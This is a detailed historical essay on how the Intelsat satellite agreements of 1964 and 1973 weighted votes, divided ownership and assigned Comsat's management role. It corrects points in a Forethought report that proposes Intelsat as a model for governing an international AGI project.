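# Intelsat's interim and definitive agreements as a model for an international AGI project

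## What Intelsat was and why the United States wanted partners

Intelsat was the international organisation that owned and ran the first global commercial communications satellite system, from 1964 until its privatisation in 2001. The United States quickly got provisional terms that gave it a majority of the votes and put an American company in charge of the satellites. In exchange, it agreed that the members would renegotiate the whole arrangement within a few years. The new terms, in force from 1973, took away much of the American advantage.

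Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents the Intelsat agreements as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as an AI model, or a collection of models, that can match the most capable people at essentially every economically relevant cognitive task. The proposal relies heavily on the history of 1961 to 1964, when the United States could probably have built a satellite system alone but sought partners anyway. Its outline of those years is sound, but it needs correcting on several points, based on historians' work and the U.S. government's own papers, and some of the corrections bear on why the partners mattered.

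### The satellites and the ground

A communications satellite is a radio relay. A telephone call from New York to Paris travelled over ordinary lines to an earth station, a large antenna with its transmitter and receiver, which beamed the signal up to the satellite. The satellite amplified the signal and sent it down to a second station in France, and French lines carried it the rest of the way. The 1964 treaty, printed as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), defines the "space segment" as the satellites and the equipment that tracks and controls them. The space segment did not include earth stations, which members owned themselves.

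Even a country that owned every satellite in orbit could carry no international calls unless other governments built ground stations in their own countries or let someone else build them. It would also need radio frequencies, which governments allot through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency where each country has one vote.

The choice of orbit mattered almost as much. A satellite at medium altitude, a few thousand miles up, soon passes out of view, so a system needs many of them, and each earth station needs one antenna to follow the satellite in use, another to pick up the next, and perhaps a spare. A satellite in synchronous, or geosynchronous, orbit, about 22,300 miles up, keeps pace with the earth's rotation and stays over one spot, so a station needs only one nearly fixed antenna. Whalen estimates in *Communications Satellites*, a short history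 for NASA, that early stations could cost as much as $10 million in 1960 dollars. A country with few calls to make could hardly afford two or three antennas.

### Why Washington did not leave it to AT&T

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls originating in the United States, asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch an experimental satellite, with a working system to follow soon after. The government had no policy to apply, and Whalen writes that the request surprised it. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the White House Space Council under Kennedy, recalled inheriting "confusion" in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Edward C. Welsh* (1984). However, the historian Hugh Slotten, in *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, describes an earlier policy under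 Eisenhower that the Kennedy administration overturned, partly because of Soviet competition.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first man into space. Kennedy wrote to Vice President Lyndon Johnson on 20 April, and Johnson replied on 28 April, recommending a moon landing and a global satellite system. *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015) cites both letters. Kennedy announced the two projects together in May. The United States was behind in manned flight but ahead in communications satellites. William Gilbert Carter, for about a year the only State Department official working full-time on the subject, recalled the mood in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985): "Let's do something with it that gets us some credit around the world."

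An AT&T system would have earned Washington little of that credit in the places where it most wanted it. The company favoured medium-altitude satellites, and most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe. Carter called the design "a cable in the sky", fit only for busy routes. He thought several European telephone administrations liked it because calls between the northern and southern hemispheres passed through London or Paris, and the British and French wanted to keep them there for the revenue and the commercial intelligence. Forethought also cites the Justice Department's worry about monopoly. The State Department objected because AT&T had always dealt directly with foreign telephone authorities, and the diplomats did not want a company conducting such politically important talks.

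Forethought goes further and credits the government with steering the technology itself, from medium altitude to the synchronous orbit. Washington did take the decision out of AT&T's hands, but it is harder to show that Washington then made the decision. Carter's account supports Forethought. He dated the decision to an ITU conference in Geneva in the autumn of 1963, where American officials set up a link through an experimental synchronous satellite and invited delegates to ring their ambassadors at the United Nations. AT&T had argued that the transmission delay at that height would ruin a conversation, yet the heads of telephone administrations were able to hold one. But the matter was still open months later. American officials preparing for talks in Rome in February 1964 expected Comsat, the company Congress had set up to run the American side, to choose its basic system in September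 1965, according to a position paper in *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a State Department volume of documents from the Johnson years. The treaty that August also left the later satellite types "to be determined". Comsat eventually turned down a joint medium-orbit design from AT&T and the electronics company RCA, and Whalen lists cost among its reasons.

Forethought's account of military preferences needs more correction. It says the Defense Department wanted a synchronous civilian system because the ground stations would be simple and perhaps portable. That fits 1961, when the department was developing its own synchronous satellite, Advent, but it cancelled Advent in 1962 over complexity, launcher delays and cost. By May 1964 Chet Holifield, who chaired the House subcommittee on military operations, was telling President Johnson that the department had long been ready to build a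 medium-altitude system, and that if Comsat went synchronous "the military specifications will not be met". Meanwhile the department was negotiating to share Comsat's satellites, which alarmed the partners Washington hoped to recruit. A British diplomat reported that the European governments thought the idea a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system with half its capacity set aside for the American military. The Pentagon's interest may have contributed to the case against AT&T, but by 1964 it was making it harder to find partners.

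Scholars disagree about how sincere the concern for poor countries was. In *Hugh R. Slotten, Beyond Sputnik and the Space Race*, a review of Slotten's book on Intelsat's origins, Siddiqi (2025) finds Slotten too generous on this point. Siddiqi sees "lip service" to a global system by a government that meant to keep power for itself, and notes that few countries outside Western Europe were invited to the talks. Carter came to the job from the American foreign aid agency and clearly did care which countries could afford an antenna. The same policy could have reflected both that concern and the government's wish to keep control.

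### The 1962 Act and Comsat

Throughout 1961, government departments disagreed about who should own the American share. According to Forethought, the Defense Department preferred a private owner because it feared that public ownership would mean slow legislation. The State Department wanted public ownership, which it thought would look better abroad and let it negotiate with other governments. The Justice Department also favoured public ownership because it was concerned about monopoly. Congress settled the question with the Communications Satellite Act, which it passed on 27 August 1962 and Kennedy signed four days later. The act authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private, profit-making company with a public mandate.

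The opening sections of the Communications Satellite Act of 1962, reprinted in Comsat's tenth-anniversary history, commit the United States to building a commercial satellite system "in conjunction and in cooperation with other countries" as quickly as practicable. The system was to serve "economically less developed countries" as well as rich ones, and all authorised users were to have access without discrimination. The United States would participate through a private corporation regulated by the government.

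Comsat was legally established on 1 February 1963. On 2 June 1964 it sold ten million shares at $20 each, raising about $196 million after costs. Half the shares went to more than 130,000 public shareholders and half to 163 communications carriers. The public shareholders elected six of Comsat's fifteen directors, the carriers elected six, and the US president appointed three with the Senate's consent. Congress had denied AT&T a satellite system of its own but let it buy shares in Comsat. At the end of 1972 AT&T still held about 2.9 million shares, nearly all that the carriers still owned.

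The Act was less clear about who spoke for the United States abroad. Under the bill that left committee, Comsat was to make the international arrangements, keep the State Department informed and take whatever advice it offered. A group of senators filibustered, partly over this, and stopped only in return for further hearings. At those hearings, Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that because the president conducts foreign policy and the secretary is the president's agent, the department decides which negotiations matter enough for it to lead. Carter had helped to prepare this argument, and friendly senators repeated it on the floor. It settled the principle better than the practice, and in March 1964 Abram Chayes, the department's legal adviser, was still reporting that most of Congress wanted as little State Department involvement as possible.

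### Bargaining, 1962 to 1964

The United States had no plan for the international organisation itself. When Britain and Canada asked for talks in September 1962, weeks after the signing, some American officials at first thought they could not accept because they had nothing to say. Carter wrote a position paper and got about fourteen agencies to clear it, and the three governments met in Washington from 29 to 31 October. The Americans offered shared ownership of the satellites, a part in decisions and, with careful qualifications, a chance for foreign firms to win contracts. They said they would not dictate the terms, but they wanted to move fast.

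Forethought is right that the United States committed itself to a joint system before consulting anyone about its form, but AT&T and then NASA had already arranged for foreign earth stations to take part in satellite experiments. By the time Intelsat's first satellite flew, there were stations in Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan. Leonard Jaffe, who managed NASA's programme, said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Leonard Jaffe* (1985) that the later participants in Intelsat first came together in those experiments. These earlier contacts make the two years between the Act and the treaty look a little less remarkable.

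Some in the State Department wanted to negotiate through the United Nations. Most opposed this because, in a body with one vote per country, the talks would turn into "a debating society", as Carter put it, and the United States would lose the weighted voting it wanted. Forethought adds that they feared Soviet delegates would stall. British officials also favored weighted voting, and Slotten found that their model was the International Monetary Fund, where countries that contribute more money get more votes. The United States was still careful to be courteous to the Soviet Union. It had proposed exploratory talks in February 1963 and received a positive answer a year later. Chayes then advised meeting in June 1964, because by then the European negotiations should be far enough along that "the risks of Soviet participation would be minimal". American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva that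 month. The Soviets objected to an American majority based on telephone traffic and did not join.

So Washington negotiated with the countries whose traffic would make the system profitable, starting with Western Europe. Comsat and the carriers that advised it at the start wanted to deal with each country separately, as telephone companies always had. Carter toured European capitals in November 1962 and came away believing that the governments there had recognised that negotiating one at a time would leave them weak against the Americans. They organised, and by February 1964 a European Conference on Satellite Communications represented 22 governments, with an Italian diplomat, Egidio Ortona, as its negotiator. When Chayes proposed informal bilateral sessions that March, Ortona replied that the members "are determined to negotiate in common".

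Forethought treats the European bloc as a convenience to the United States, since one negotiation is quicker than many. The State Department may have come to agree, but Comsat did not. Chayes reported that Comsat's insistence on separate talks irritated the Europeans. He was unsure how hard to press the company, because doing so would make the department responsible for the result.

The Americans wanted other countries at the negotiations to counterbalance a European bloc, and they insisted on Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's timeline is slightly early in placing all three at the exploratory meeting in Rome in February 1964, because the Europeans invited only the United States and Canada. Carter recalled separate talks with the Japanese and the Australians in Tokyo, in February or March as best he could remember, and the papers Slotten cites list all three countries for the London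 session that June.

Both the United States and the European governments thought American bargaining power would probably decline. The Rome position paper says that it "may well be at its peak during the early years of the system", while the United States had a monopoly on launch rockets and the technology. European governments had considered a rival system and seen that they could not build one, and it would be years before they could launch a communications satellite on their own rocket. They could expect to be stronger later, so they feared a permanent settlement made while they were weak. American officials guessed that they might have to give assurances about the final organisation to get Comsat accepted as manager of the first one. Carter said the American side proposed calling the agreements "interim" with this European fear in mind. He thought Comsat expected to keep a leading role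 when the renegotiation came if it did the job well.

Some in Washington wanted the United States to build the system itself and let other countries use it, and Comsat's share sale was meant to raise enough money for this. Carter thought the size of the sale was partly a negotiating ploy to show the British that nobody needed their money. But the same position paper describes some European participation as desirable for a commercially viable system, and every international call needed an earth station at the other end. The United States wanted a global system for prestige, and the need for earth stations abroad partly explains why it wanted willing partners.

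### A treaty and a contract

On 20 August 1964 the negotiators opened two linked documents for signature. The Agreement was a treaty between governments, known as parties. The Special Agreement was a commercial contract covering payments, charges and procurement. Each government either signed the contract itself or named a "communications entity, public or private" to sign it, and whoever signed was the signatory. The United States government was a party, and its signatory was Comsat. The signatories put up the money and owned the space segment. Each country's own law governed the dealings between its government and the signatory it named.

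The treaty did not take effect for a government until its signatory had signed the contract, and if a government withdrew, its signatory had to leave too. Telephone carriers kept their independence in one respect, because they still agreed directly with each other how to divide the revenue from calls.

Carter believed that this structure saved the negotiation. Diplomats and telephone officials distrusted each other on both sides of the Atlantic, and with two documents each group had something to sign. He thought a single text might have led to "major explosions" between Comsat and the State Department, and then to trouble in Congress. He was recalling his own success two decades later, so his account calls for some caution, but Chayes's memoranda from the spring of 1964 support what he said about the friction. The split was less sharp outside the United States, because in most other countries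 the telephone administration was part of the state.

### Main dates, 1961 to 1973

- **25 May 1961:** Kennedy commits the United States to a global satellite system.
- **31 August 1962:** Kennedy signs the Communications Satellite Act.
- **29–31 October 1962:** American, British and Canadian officials hold the first talks.
- **1 February 1963:** Comsat comes into legal existence.
- **February 1964:** American, Canadian and European delegations meet in Rome.
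- **20 August 1964:** The interim agreements open for signature and enter into force.
- **6 April 1965:** Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, goes into orbit.
- **24 February 1969:** The conference on definitive arrangements opens in Washington.
- **July 1969:** Intelsat completes global coverage, days before the moon landing.
- **August 1971:** The definitive arrangements open for signature.
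- **12 February 1973:** The definitive arrangements replace the interim agreements.

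## How votes were weighted in 1964 and after 1973

The Special Agreement of August 1964 ended with a list of its nineteen expected signatories and a percentage quota for each. The quota set how much of the space segment a signatory paid for and owned, and how many votes it had on the Interim Communications Satellite Committee (the Interim Committee), which governed Intelsat until 1973. Comsat cast the American votes.

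### What the quotas measured

The United States had a quota of 61.0 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Italy 2.2, and Japan and Switzerland 2.0 each. The remaining ten signatories, all in Western Europe, shared 5.7 percent. Forethought's report gives the American quota as 60.1, but the nineteen quotas in the UK Foreign Office text add up to 100 only if it is 61.0.

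According to an American paper of October 1967 in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, the negotiators tried to match each country's quota to its probable use of the satellites. They worked mainly from estimates of the long-distance telephone traffic suitable for satellite in 1968. An ITU planning committee had produced the estimates in Rome in 1963, and traffic experts refined them in Montreal in April 1964. The paper concedes that the estimates were "necessarily preliminary and incomplete". They took too little account of traffic other than voice calls, and of places that would get their first modern connections from the satellites.

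Such a method favours countries whose people already make many long-distance calls. Forethought adds that calls of more than 2,000 kilometres within one country's territory also counted. That raised the American figure further, because the mainland had traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

After 1964 a country's votes depended on its quota rather than its actual use of the system. A quota changed only when members joined or left, or when a signatory declined to pay its part of any spending above the first $200 million and others covered it. An American paper predicted a "substantial imbalance" between quotas and use by 1969. Doyle and Miller (1968) remarked in *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of position papers that American officials wrote before the renegotiation, that almost every member had at some time wanted a larger share.

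A signatory's votes were of little use without a seat on the Interim Committee, and it needed a quota of at least 1.5 to send its own representative. Nine of the nineteen signatories qualified. Smaller signatories could send a joint representative if their quotas added up to at least 1.5. Denmark, Norway and Sweden together had exactly 1.5, as did Spain and Portugal, so the drafters may have chosen the threshold with such groups in mind. New members would reduce everyone's quota and push these groups below 1.5, so the treaty provided that no signatory or group could lose its seat through such a reduction. By November 1968 Intelsat had 63 member countries and 18 seats on the Committee, one of them shared by thirteen Arab countries.

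### The rules of Article V

Article V of the treaty required the Interim Committee to try for unanimity first. If that failed, it could decide by a majority of the votes cast, and Comsat alone held a majority with its 61 votes.

Fourteen listed matters needed more than that. They were:

- the type of satellite system to build
- general standards for earth stations
- the main categories of the budget
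- adjustments to the accounts
- the charge for using the satellites
- calls for money beyond the original estimate
- contracts worth more than $500,000
- launches
- the quotas of governments that signed later
- the financial terms for governments that joined after the signing period
- withdrawals
- recommendations to amend the Special Agreement
- the Committee's own rules of procedure
- Comsat's pay as manager

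The list covers most of the large decisions. A simple majority could decide other matters, including the approval of individual earth stations, the allotment of satellite capacity, the tender conditions for contracts between $125,000 and $500,000, and most instructions to the manager. Comsat could outvote all the other members combined on these matters.

For a listed matter, the votes in favour had to exceed the vote of the largest member "by not less than 12.5". The United States had 61 of the 100 votes, so a proposal needed 73.5 to pass, and opponents needed more than 26.5 to block it.

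If every quota was represented at a meeting, the United States could block any decision, since all the other members together had 39 votes. Western Europe's fifteen signatories could also block a decision if they voted together, since they had 30.5 votes and needed more than 26.5. But if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States, the European block would fail if Britain, France or West Germany alone defected.

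The United States needed 12.5 votes from other members. Two partners could supply them if one was Britain and the other was France or West Germany. France and West Germany together had only 12.2. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so with their support the United States still needed four votes from Europe.

### The sixty-day rule

The treaty included a way to break deadlocks. If the Committee had not decided on a proposal within sixty days, the required margin on some matters fell from 12.5 to 8.5, and the proposal then needed 69.5 votes to pass. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 69.5, so Western Europe's 30.5 votes were no longer enough to block it.

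Forethought points out that the 8.5-point margin equals the combined votes of the three non-European partners. It is hard to believe this is a coincidence, though the treaty gives no reason for the number. The lower margin gave each of the three considerable power in a dispute with a united Europe, because the United States then needed all of them. Even Japan, with 2.0 votes, could have defeated a proposal by joining the Europeans. Britain's 8.4 votes were 0.1 short of the margin, so even after sixty days the United States could not carry a listed matter with a single partner.

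Under the treaty, a united Western Europe could still block some decisions permanently, although Forethought concludes that the lower margin prevented this. The margin fell for only four of the fourteen matters: the choice of satellite system, budget categories, individual contracts and launches. Even for those, it fell only for decisions about the first satellites and the later ones needed for basic global coverage, which the treaty's signatories hoped to reach in late 1967. The 12.5-point margin applied without a time limit to the other ten matters and to decisions about later improvements and extensions. Western Europe could therefore have refused indefinitely to approve a new charge for using the satellites or a new rate of pay for Comsat.

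The quorum rule used the same 8.5 points, so a meeting needed representatives with at least 69.5 votes. The Committee therefore could never meet without Comsat, but Comsat could hold a valid meeting with Canada, Australia and Japan and no European representatives.

### What new members did to the balance

Any member of the ITU could join Intelsat, and the treaty reduced every existing quota in proportion to make room for newcomers. Signatories that were not on the original list could together hold no more than 17 percent, so at that limit each original quota would shrink to 83 percent of its first value. The American quota would fall from 61 percent to 50.63 percent, a little above the 50.5 percent that Forethought gives as the floor. Western Europe's quota would fall from 30.5 percent to about 25.3 percent, and the combined quota of Canada, Australia and Japan from 8.5 percent to about 7.1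 percent.

| | Original quotas | With newcomers at 17 percent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 | 50.63 |
| Western Europe | 30.5 | 25.32 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 7.06 |
| Newcomers | 0 | 17.0 |
| Votes needed to pass a listed matter | 73.5 | 63.13 |
| Votes needed to block it | more than 26.5 | more than 36.87 |
| Votes needed to pass after sixty days, where the lower margin applied | 69.5 | 59.13 |
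| Votes needed to block it then | more than 30.5 | more than 40.87 |

The United States kept its majority and its veto, but Western Europe could no longer block a proposal by itself. The total needed to pass a proposal was the American vote plus a fixed 12.5 points. As members joined and the American vote shrank, that total fell and the total needed to block rose. Europe's own votes were also falling. At the 17 percent limit, a united Europe would have needed more than eleven further votes to block, and Canada, Australia and Japan together could have supplied only seven.

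Western Europe would have lost its ability to block decisions alone well before that limit. If newcomers hold *n* percent, it has 30.5 − 0.305*n* votes and needs more than 26.5 + 0.61*n* to block, so it loses that ability when *n* reaches about 4.4.

Forethought's statement that the rule required some European votes is right in 1964 but not at full dilution, when the United States could have found its 12.5 extra votes among the newcomers alone. Before anyone else joined, the United States needed 12.5 of the 39 votes held by others, or about a third. At full dilution it needed 12.5 of about 49, or a quarter. Giving up ten percentage points made it easier for the United States to get its way, provided that the new members were willing to vote with it.

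How far this went depended on the size of the newcomers' quotas. From early 1966 the Committee admitted small countries at 0.05 percent each. By November 1968 about 44 of the 63 members were newcomers. If each had joined at that minimum, together they would have held only about 2.2 percent, and Europe would have kept its block. But the larger countries that joined after August 1964, such as India and Brazil, could push the total past 4.4 percent.

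Assuming that every quota had a representative also makes the United States look somewhat stronger than it was. As the American paper of 1967 acknowledged, some of the smaller members belonged to no group with a seat. Nobody could cast their votes, but the number of votes needed to pass a listed matter stayed the same, so an unrepresented quota had the same effect as a vote against. If newcomers had held the full 17 percent and five points of it had lacked a seat, about 31.9 opposing votes would have been enough to block instead of 36.9, though Western Europe would still have needed other members' votes to reach that number.

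### How often the Interim Committee voted

Forethought reports that most of the Committee's decisions were unanimous, but it does not give the number of formal votes or describe how they divided. A largely unanimous record is not surprising, since the treaty required members to seek unanimity and they shared an interest in getting satellites into orbit.

Unanimity is weak evidence that the weights did not matter. On an ordinary matter, a member that disagreed with Comsat knew it would lose a vote and had little reason to ask for one. On a listed matter, Comsat knew how many European votes it needed and had good reason to settle the terms before the meeting. The decision would be unanimous in either case, but the quotas would still have shaped it. The members seem to have thought that the formal rules mattered, since the American veto became one of the main complaints when they discussed the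 permanent organisation.

### The three bodies that voted after 1973

The definitive arrangements replaced the Interim Committee with three bodies. The text in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) gives their membership and voting rules:

| Body | Members | Votes | Main decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
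| Assembly of Parties | All member governments | One each | Amendments to the treaty; confirming the Director General |
| Meeting of Signatories | All signatories | One each | General rules on access and charges; raising the limit on capital |
| Board of Governors | About twenty governors, plus up to five for regional groups | Weighted, with a limit of 40 percent | Satellites, contracts, budgets and charges |

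In the definitive agreements, Article VIII gives each signatory one vote in the Meeting of Signatories. Both the Meeting and the Assembly decided matters of substance by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Forethought's table of the agreements wrongly describes voting in the Meeting as weighted by usage.

The treaty called the Assembly the "principal organ" of Intelsat but gave it limited power over the business. The Assembly could consider general policy and long-term aims and send its views to the other bodies, which had to give them "due and proper consideration". The Board also had to report what it had done about those views and why. No body could interfere with a power that the treaty gave to another, so the Assembly could not overrule the Board on a satellite contract. The Assembly did make the final decision on treaty amendments, on the appointment of the Director General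 who would eventually run the organisation, and on whether a government that had broken its obligations should count as having withdrawn.

American officials had wanted an assembly of about this strength. Doyle and Miller advised giving it whatever would raise its prestige without taking away "the basic decision-making power" of the governing body. They accepted that an assembly with little real power should vote by country, and thought this was politically necessary. They thought the United States might insist on a weighted majority as well as a majority of members if the assembly made more important decisions.

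The Meeting of Signatories had more influence over money. It set the general rules for approving earth stations, allotting capacity and fixing charges, and only it could raise the $500 million limit on capital by more than 10 percent. But it could do these things only on the Board's recommendation. Comsat had one vote in the Meeting, the same as the smallest signatory, but it had a great deal of weight on the Board, which decided what came before the Meeting.

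### Seats on the Board of Governors

The Board took over most of the decisions listed in Article V of the 1964 agreement. Larger investors still had more votes, but the new treaty changed who could sit on the Board.

Under the interim agreements, a seat required a fixed investment share of 1.5 percent. For a seat on the new Board, the minimum was at first the share of the thirteenth-largest signatory. After that, the Meeting of Signatories reset the minimum every year to keep the Board at about twenty governors. If the Board had twenty to twenty-two governors, the Meeting used the share of the signatory at the same rank as before. If it had more than twenty-two, the Meeting used the share of a higher-ranked signatory, and if it had fewer than twenty, that of a lower-ranked one. Signatories below the minimum could still combine their shares to reach it.

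The treaty also let any five or more signatories from one ITU region have a governor regardless of their combined share, up to two governors for each region and five in all. The United States had suggested seats for groups of five in June 1968. Doyle and Miller explained that, with the old 1.5 percent minimum, many countries in Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific would have had no seat for years unless they joined very large groups like the Arab one. A regional governor still had only the votes that the group's shares earned, but the seat gave the group influence beyond those votes because some of the Board's rules counted governors instead of shares.

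### The 40 percent cap

A governor's vote was based on the investment share of the signatory or group the governor represented, which Intelsat recalculated every year from use of the satellites. Only the part of the share that came from international services counted towards votes. Domestic links counted as international if they crossed the high seas or another country's territory, such as those between the American mainland and Hawaii. Links between areas separated by extreme natural barriers also counted if the Meeting of Signatories approved. A country that used Intelsat for other domestic calls paid for and owned a larger share of the system without gaining votes.

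No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the Board. In practice this limit affected only the United States, because no other member came near it. The United States had proposed a limit of 50 percent in October 1967, and negotiations lowered it to 40.

The treaty divided the votes above 40 percent equally among the other governors, which favored small members more than a division in proportion to shares would have. If the American share earned 50 percent of the votes and the Board had twenty other governors, each of them would receive half a point of the ten-point surplus. A governor with 10 percent would rise to 10.5 percent and one with 1 percent to 1.5 percent, whereas a proportional division would give them 12 and 1.2 percent. A regional governor for five countries, each at the minimum share of 0.05 percent, would triple its vote from 0.25 to 0.75 percent.

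The cap did not change the American investment. In the same example, Comsat would still contribute half the capital and own half the system, but would cast two-fifths of the votes.

### Two ways to pass a decision

Like the Interim Committee, the Board had to try for unanimity. If it failed, a proposal on a matter of substance needed the support of either at least four governors who together held at least two-thirds of all the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes they held.

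The headcount rule took away the American veto. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could always stop a proposal from passing by weight, because the other governors had only 60 percent and needed 66.7. To stop it from passing by headcount, the United States needed three other governors to withhold their support too. On a Board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States and two allies. If regional groups brought the Board to twenty-five, overruling them would take twenty-two governors, and the United States would still need three allies to block.

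Comsat could block a proposal with the support of any three other governors. A governor for five small countries was as useful to it as the governor for Britain, because the headcount rule ignored shares and the United States already had enough weight. Without the United States, other members could easily find four governors, but they needed more than a third of all the votes, or 33.4 points, from the remaining 60 percent. Four governors with small shares could not stop a proposal that the United States and most of the other large members supported.

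These results depend on an American vote of more than one-third. If it had fallen to a third or less, the United States would have needed allies with enough votes to make up the difference as well as three governors. Doyle and Miller expected the American share to stay above a third for at least three to five years.

Passing a proposal also became harder for the United States. With 40 percent of the vote, it needed another 26.7 percentage points from at least three other governors, or about 44 percent of the votes that other members held. Under Article V in 1964, it had needed 32 percent of other members' votes for the most important matters and none for ordinary ones.

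These voting thresholds closely match a European demand. In October 1968 the members of the European Conference on Satellite Communications asked that no single country, and no combination of the two or three largest investors, be able to block or impose a decision. A proposal needed the support of at least four governors to pass by weighted vote, so three large members could not impose a decision. Three governors also could not stop a proposal from passing by headcount.

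American officials had already concluded that they could not keep the veto, and Doyle and Miller would rather lose it outright than have fewer votes. They thought a rule that kept any two members from blocking a decision would do little harm, since "we almost certainly could always find" two or more others to support the United States on something important. Under the treaty, the United States needed three others to block a decision, and its share of the vote was also reduced. Whether their confidence was justified depends on how often the United States stood alone on the Board, which cannot be determined from the voting rules.

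### Quorums, procedure and amendments

The same two tests applied to attendance. The Board could meet if a majority of its governors were present and held two-thirds of the votes, or if all but three governors were present, however many votes they held. The United States could no longer prevent a meeting by staying away, as it could on the Interim Committee, unless three other governors also stayed away.

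On procedural questions each governor had one vote, and a simple majority of those voting was enough. If members disagreed about whether a question was procedural or substantive, the chairman decided, but two-thirds of the governors voting, again with one vote each, could overrule the decision. This gave the smaller members some say over when the weighted rules applied.

Amendments followed a similar pattern, but without the cap. Under Article XVII of the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), the Assembly of Parties first had to approve a change to the treaty by its usual two-thirds vote. The change then took effect if either two-thirds of the member governments ratified it and their signatories held at least two-thirds of the investment shares, or 85 percent of the governments ratified it, regardless of shares. The Operating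 Agreement, the contract between signatories that replaced the Special Agreement, had the same two tests for its own amendments, with signatories in place of governments.

While Comsat held more than a third of the investment, the United States alone could keep an amendment from passing the test that counted investment shares. The other test required approval by 85 percent of the members, so in an organisation of eighty countries the United States would have needed twelve others to refuse as well. An amendment that passed either test bound every member, including those that had voted against it, and a government that could not accept the change had to leave.

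## Who owned, paid for and managed the system

Until 1973 Intelsat was a joint venture with no legal existence apart from its members, so it could not own anything. The signatories owned the satellites and control equipment directly, in what the 1964 treaty called "undivided shares". Britain's Postmaster General, with a quota of 8.4 percent, owned that share of every piece of the space segment, rather than particular satellites or a fixed number of circuits.

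### Paying for the satellites, 1964 to 1973

The negotiators estimated that designing, building and launching the space segment would cost $200 million during the interim period, and each signatory promised to pay its quota of that sum. Under the original quotas in the UK Foreign Office text, Vatican City owed $100,000, Britain $16.8 million and Comsat $122 million. Comsat's share sale had raised more than enough to cover that amount.

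Some of this money repaid Comsat for work it had already done. Within four weeks of joining, each early signatory had to pay its quota of what Comsat had spent before the treaty opened and expected to spend in the next six months, with interest. The partners therefore helped to pay for Early Bird, which Comsat had ordered from Hughes Aircraft in April 1964, four months before there was a Committee to approve the contract. Members shared the cost of launches but not of developing the rockets.

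The Committee could ask for more than $200 million. If the total was going to pass $300 million, all the signatories had to meet in a special conference before the Committee decided. The conference could only make recommendations, so signatories without a Committee seat could give their views but could not block the decision.

No signatory had to pay its part of anything above the first $200 million. The others could cover the gap in proportion to their quotas, and the quotas would then be "adjusted accordingly". The treaty did not give a formula, but the natural one is each signatory's payments divided by total payments. Suppose the Committee had called for $50 million more and Japan, which had a 2 percent quota, had declined to pay its $1 million. Japan would have paid $4 million out of $250 million, and its quota would have dropped to 1.6 percent. If it had kept declining, its quota would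 have fallen to 1.5 percent, the minimum for a Committee seat of its own, when total payments reached about $267 million. The treaty protected a signatory's seat if newcomers diluted its quota, but not if its quota fell because it declined to pay more.

Paying to use the satellites was separate from investing in them. Every user paid a charge per unit of capacity, which the Committee was supposed to set high enough to cover running costs, repay the capital and give the owners a return on it. The repayments and return went to the signatories in proportion to their quotas. A signatory with 2 percent of the quotas and 4 percent of the use therefore paid 4 percent of the charges and received 2 percent of the capital payments, in effect renting capacity from members that used less than their share.

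### Comsat's two jobs

Comsat was the largest owner, and Article VIII of the treaty also made it the manager of the space segment. It prepared the annual programme and budget, recommended which type of satellite to build, controlled the satellites in orbit and collected the members' payments. It normally chose the contractors and signed the contracts in its own name. The signatories reimbursed its costs and paid it a further sum agreed with the Committee.

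The Committee's main check on Comsat, the manager, was its power over contracts. Comsat had to consult the Committee before inviting bids for any equipment contract that it expected to exceed $500,000, and needed the Committee's approval before placing the contract. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess designs, subject to Comsat's agreement. The approval requirement was a real limit because Comsat could not approve a large contract with its own votes. But the Committee usually voted on a contract that Comsat had already chosen, after receiving Comsat's evaluation of the bids.

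Comsat also charged American carriers for using the system. From June 1965 they paid $4,200 a month for half of a telephone circuit to Western Europe, according to Comsat's tenth-anniversary history. The other half belonged to the telephone administration at the far end. The Federal Communications Commission first gave Comsat sole responsibility for three American earth stations, then in December 1966 cut its ownership to half. Comsat made its first operating profit in the last quarter of 1967 and paid its first dividend in 1970.

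A foreign telephone administration therefore relied on a manager that had to satisfy its shareholders, including AT&T. In December 1972 the Federal Communications Commission was worried enough about AT&T's connection to Comsat to order AT&T to replace its three members of the Comsat board with people who had no ties to AT&T, according to an early 1973 issue of Comsat's magazine, COMSAT (1973).

None of this proves that Comsat managed the system for its own benefit. Intelsat had global coverage within five years of the treaty, and Comsat cut its charges to American carriers twice. But Comsat's partners had to trust it on many matters, and they had few means of replacing it, because the treaty named it as manager and set no end to its term before the interim agreements ended.

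### Who should own the satellites?

When the members met in Washington in early 1969 to negotiate the permanent terms, the American delegation wanted to keep the joint venture. The INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Committee II* (1969), which collects the legal committee's papers, contains the American argument and a Swiss reply.

The Americans argued that Intelsat did not need to be a legal person to do business, because Comsat or others could sign contracts as the members' agent. The chairman of the Interim Committee had signed the $25 million contracts for the satellite capacity that served NASA's communications network. If a new organisation signed instead, the members might no longer be liable for its debts, and contractors might hesitate to deal with it. The delegation also worried that Comsat might lose the right to deduct its share of Intelsat's costs, including the depreciation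 of the satellites, from its taxable income.

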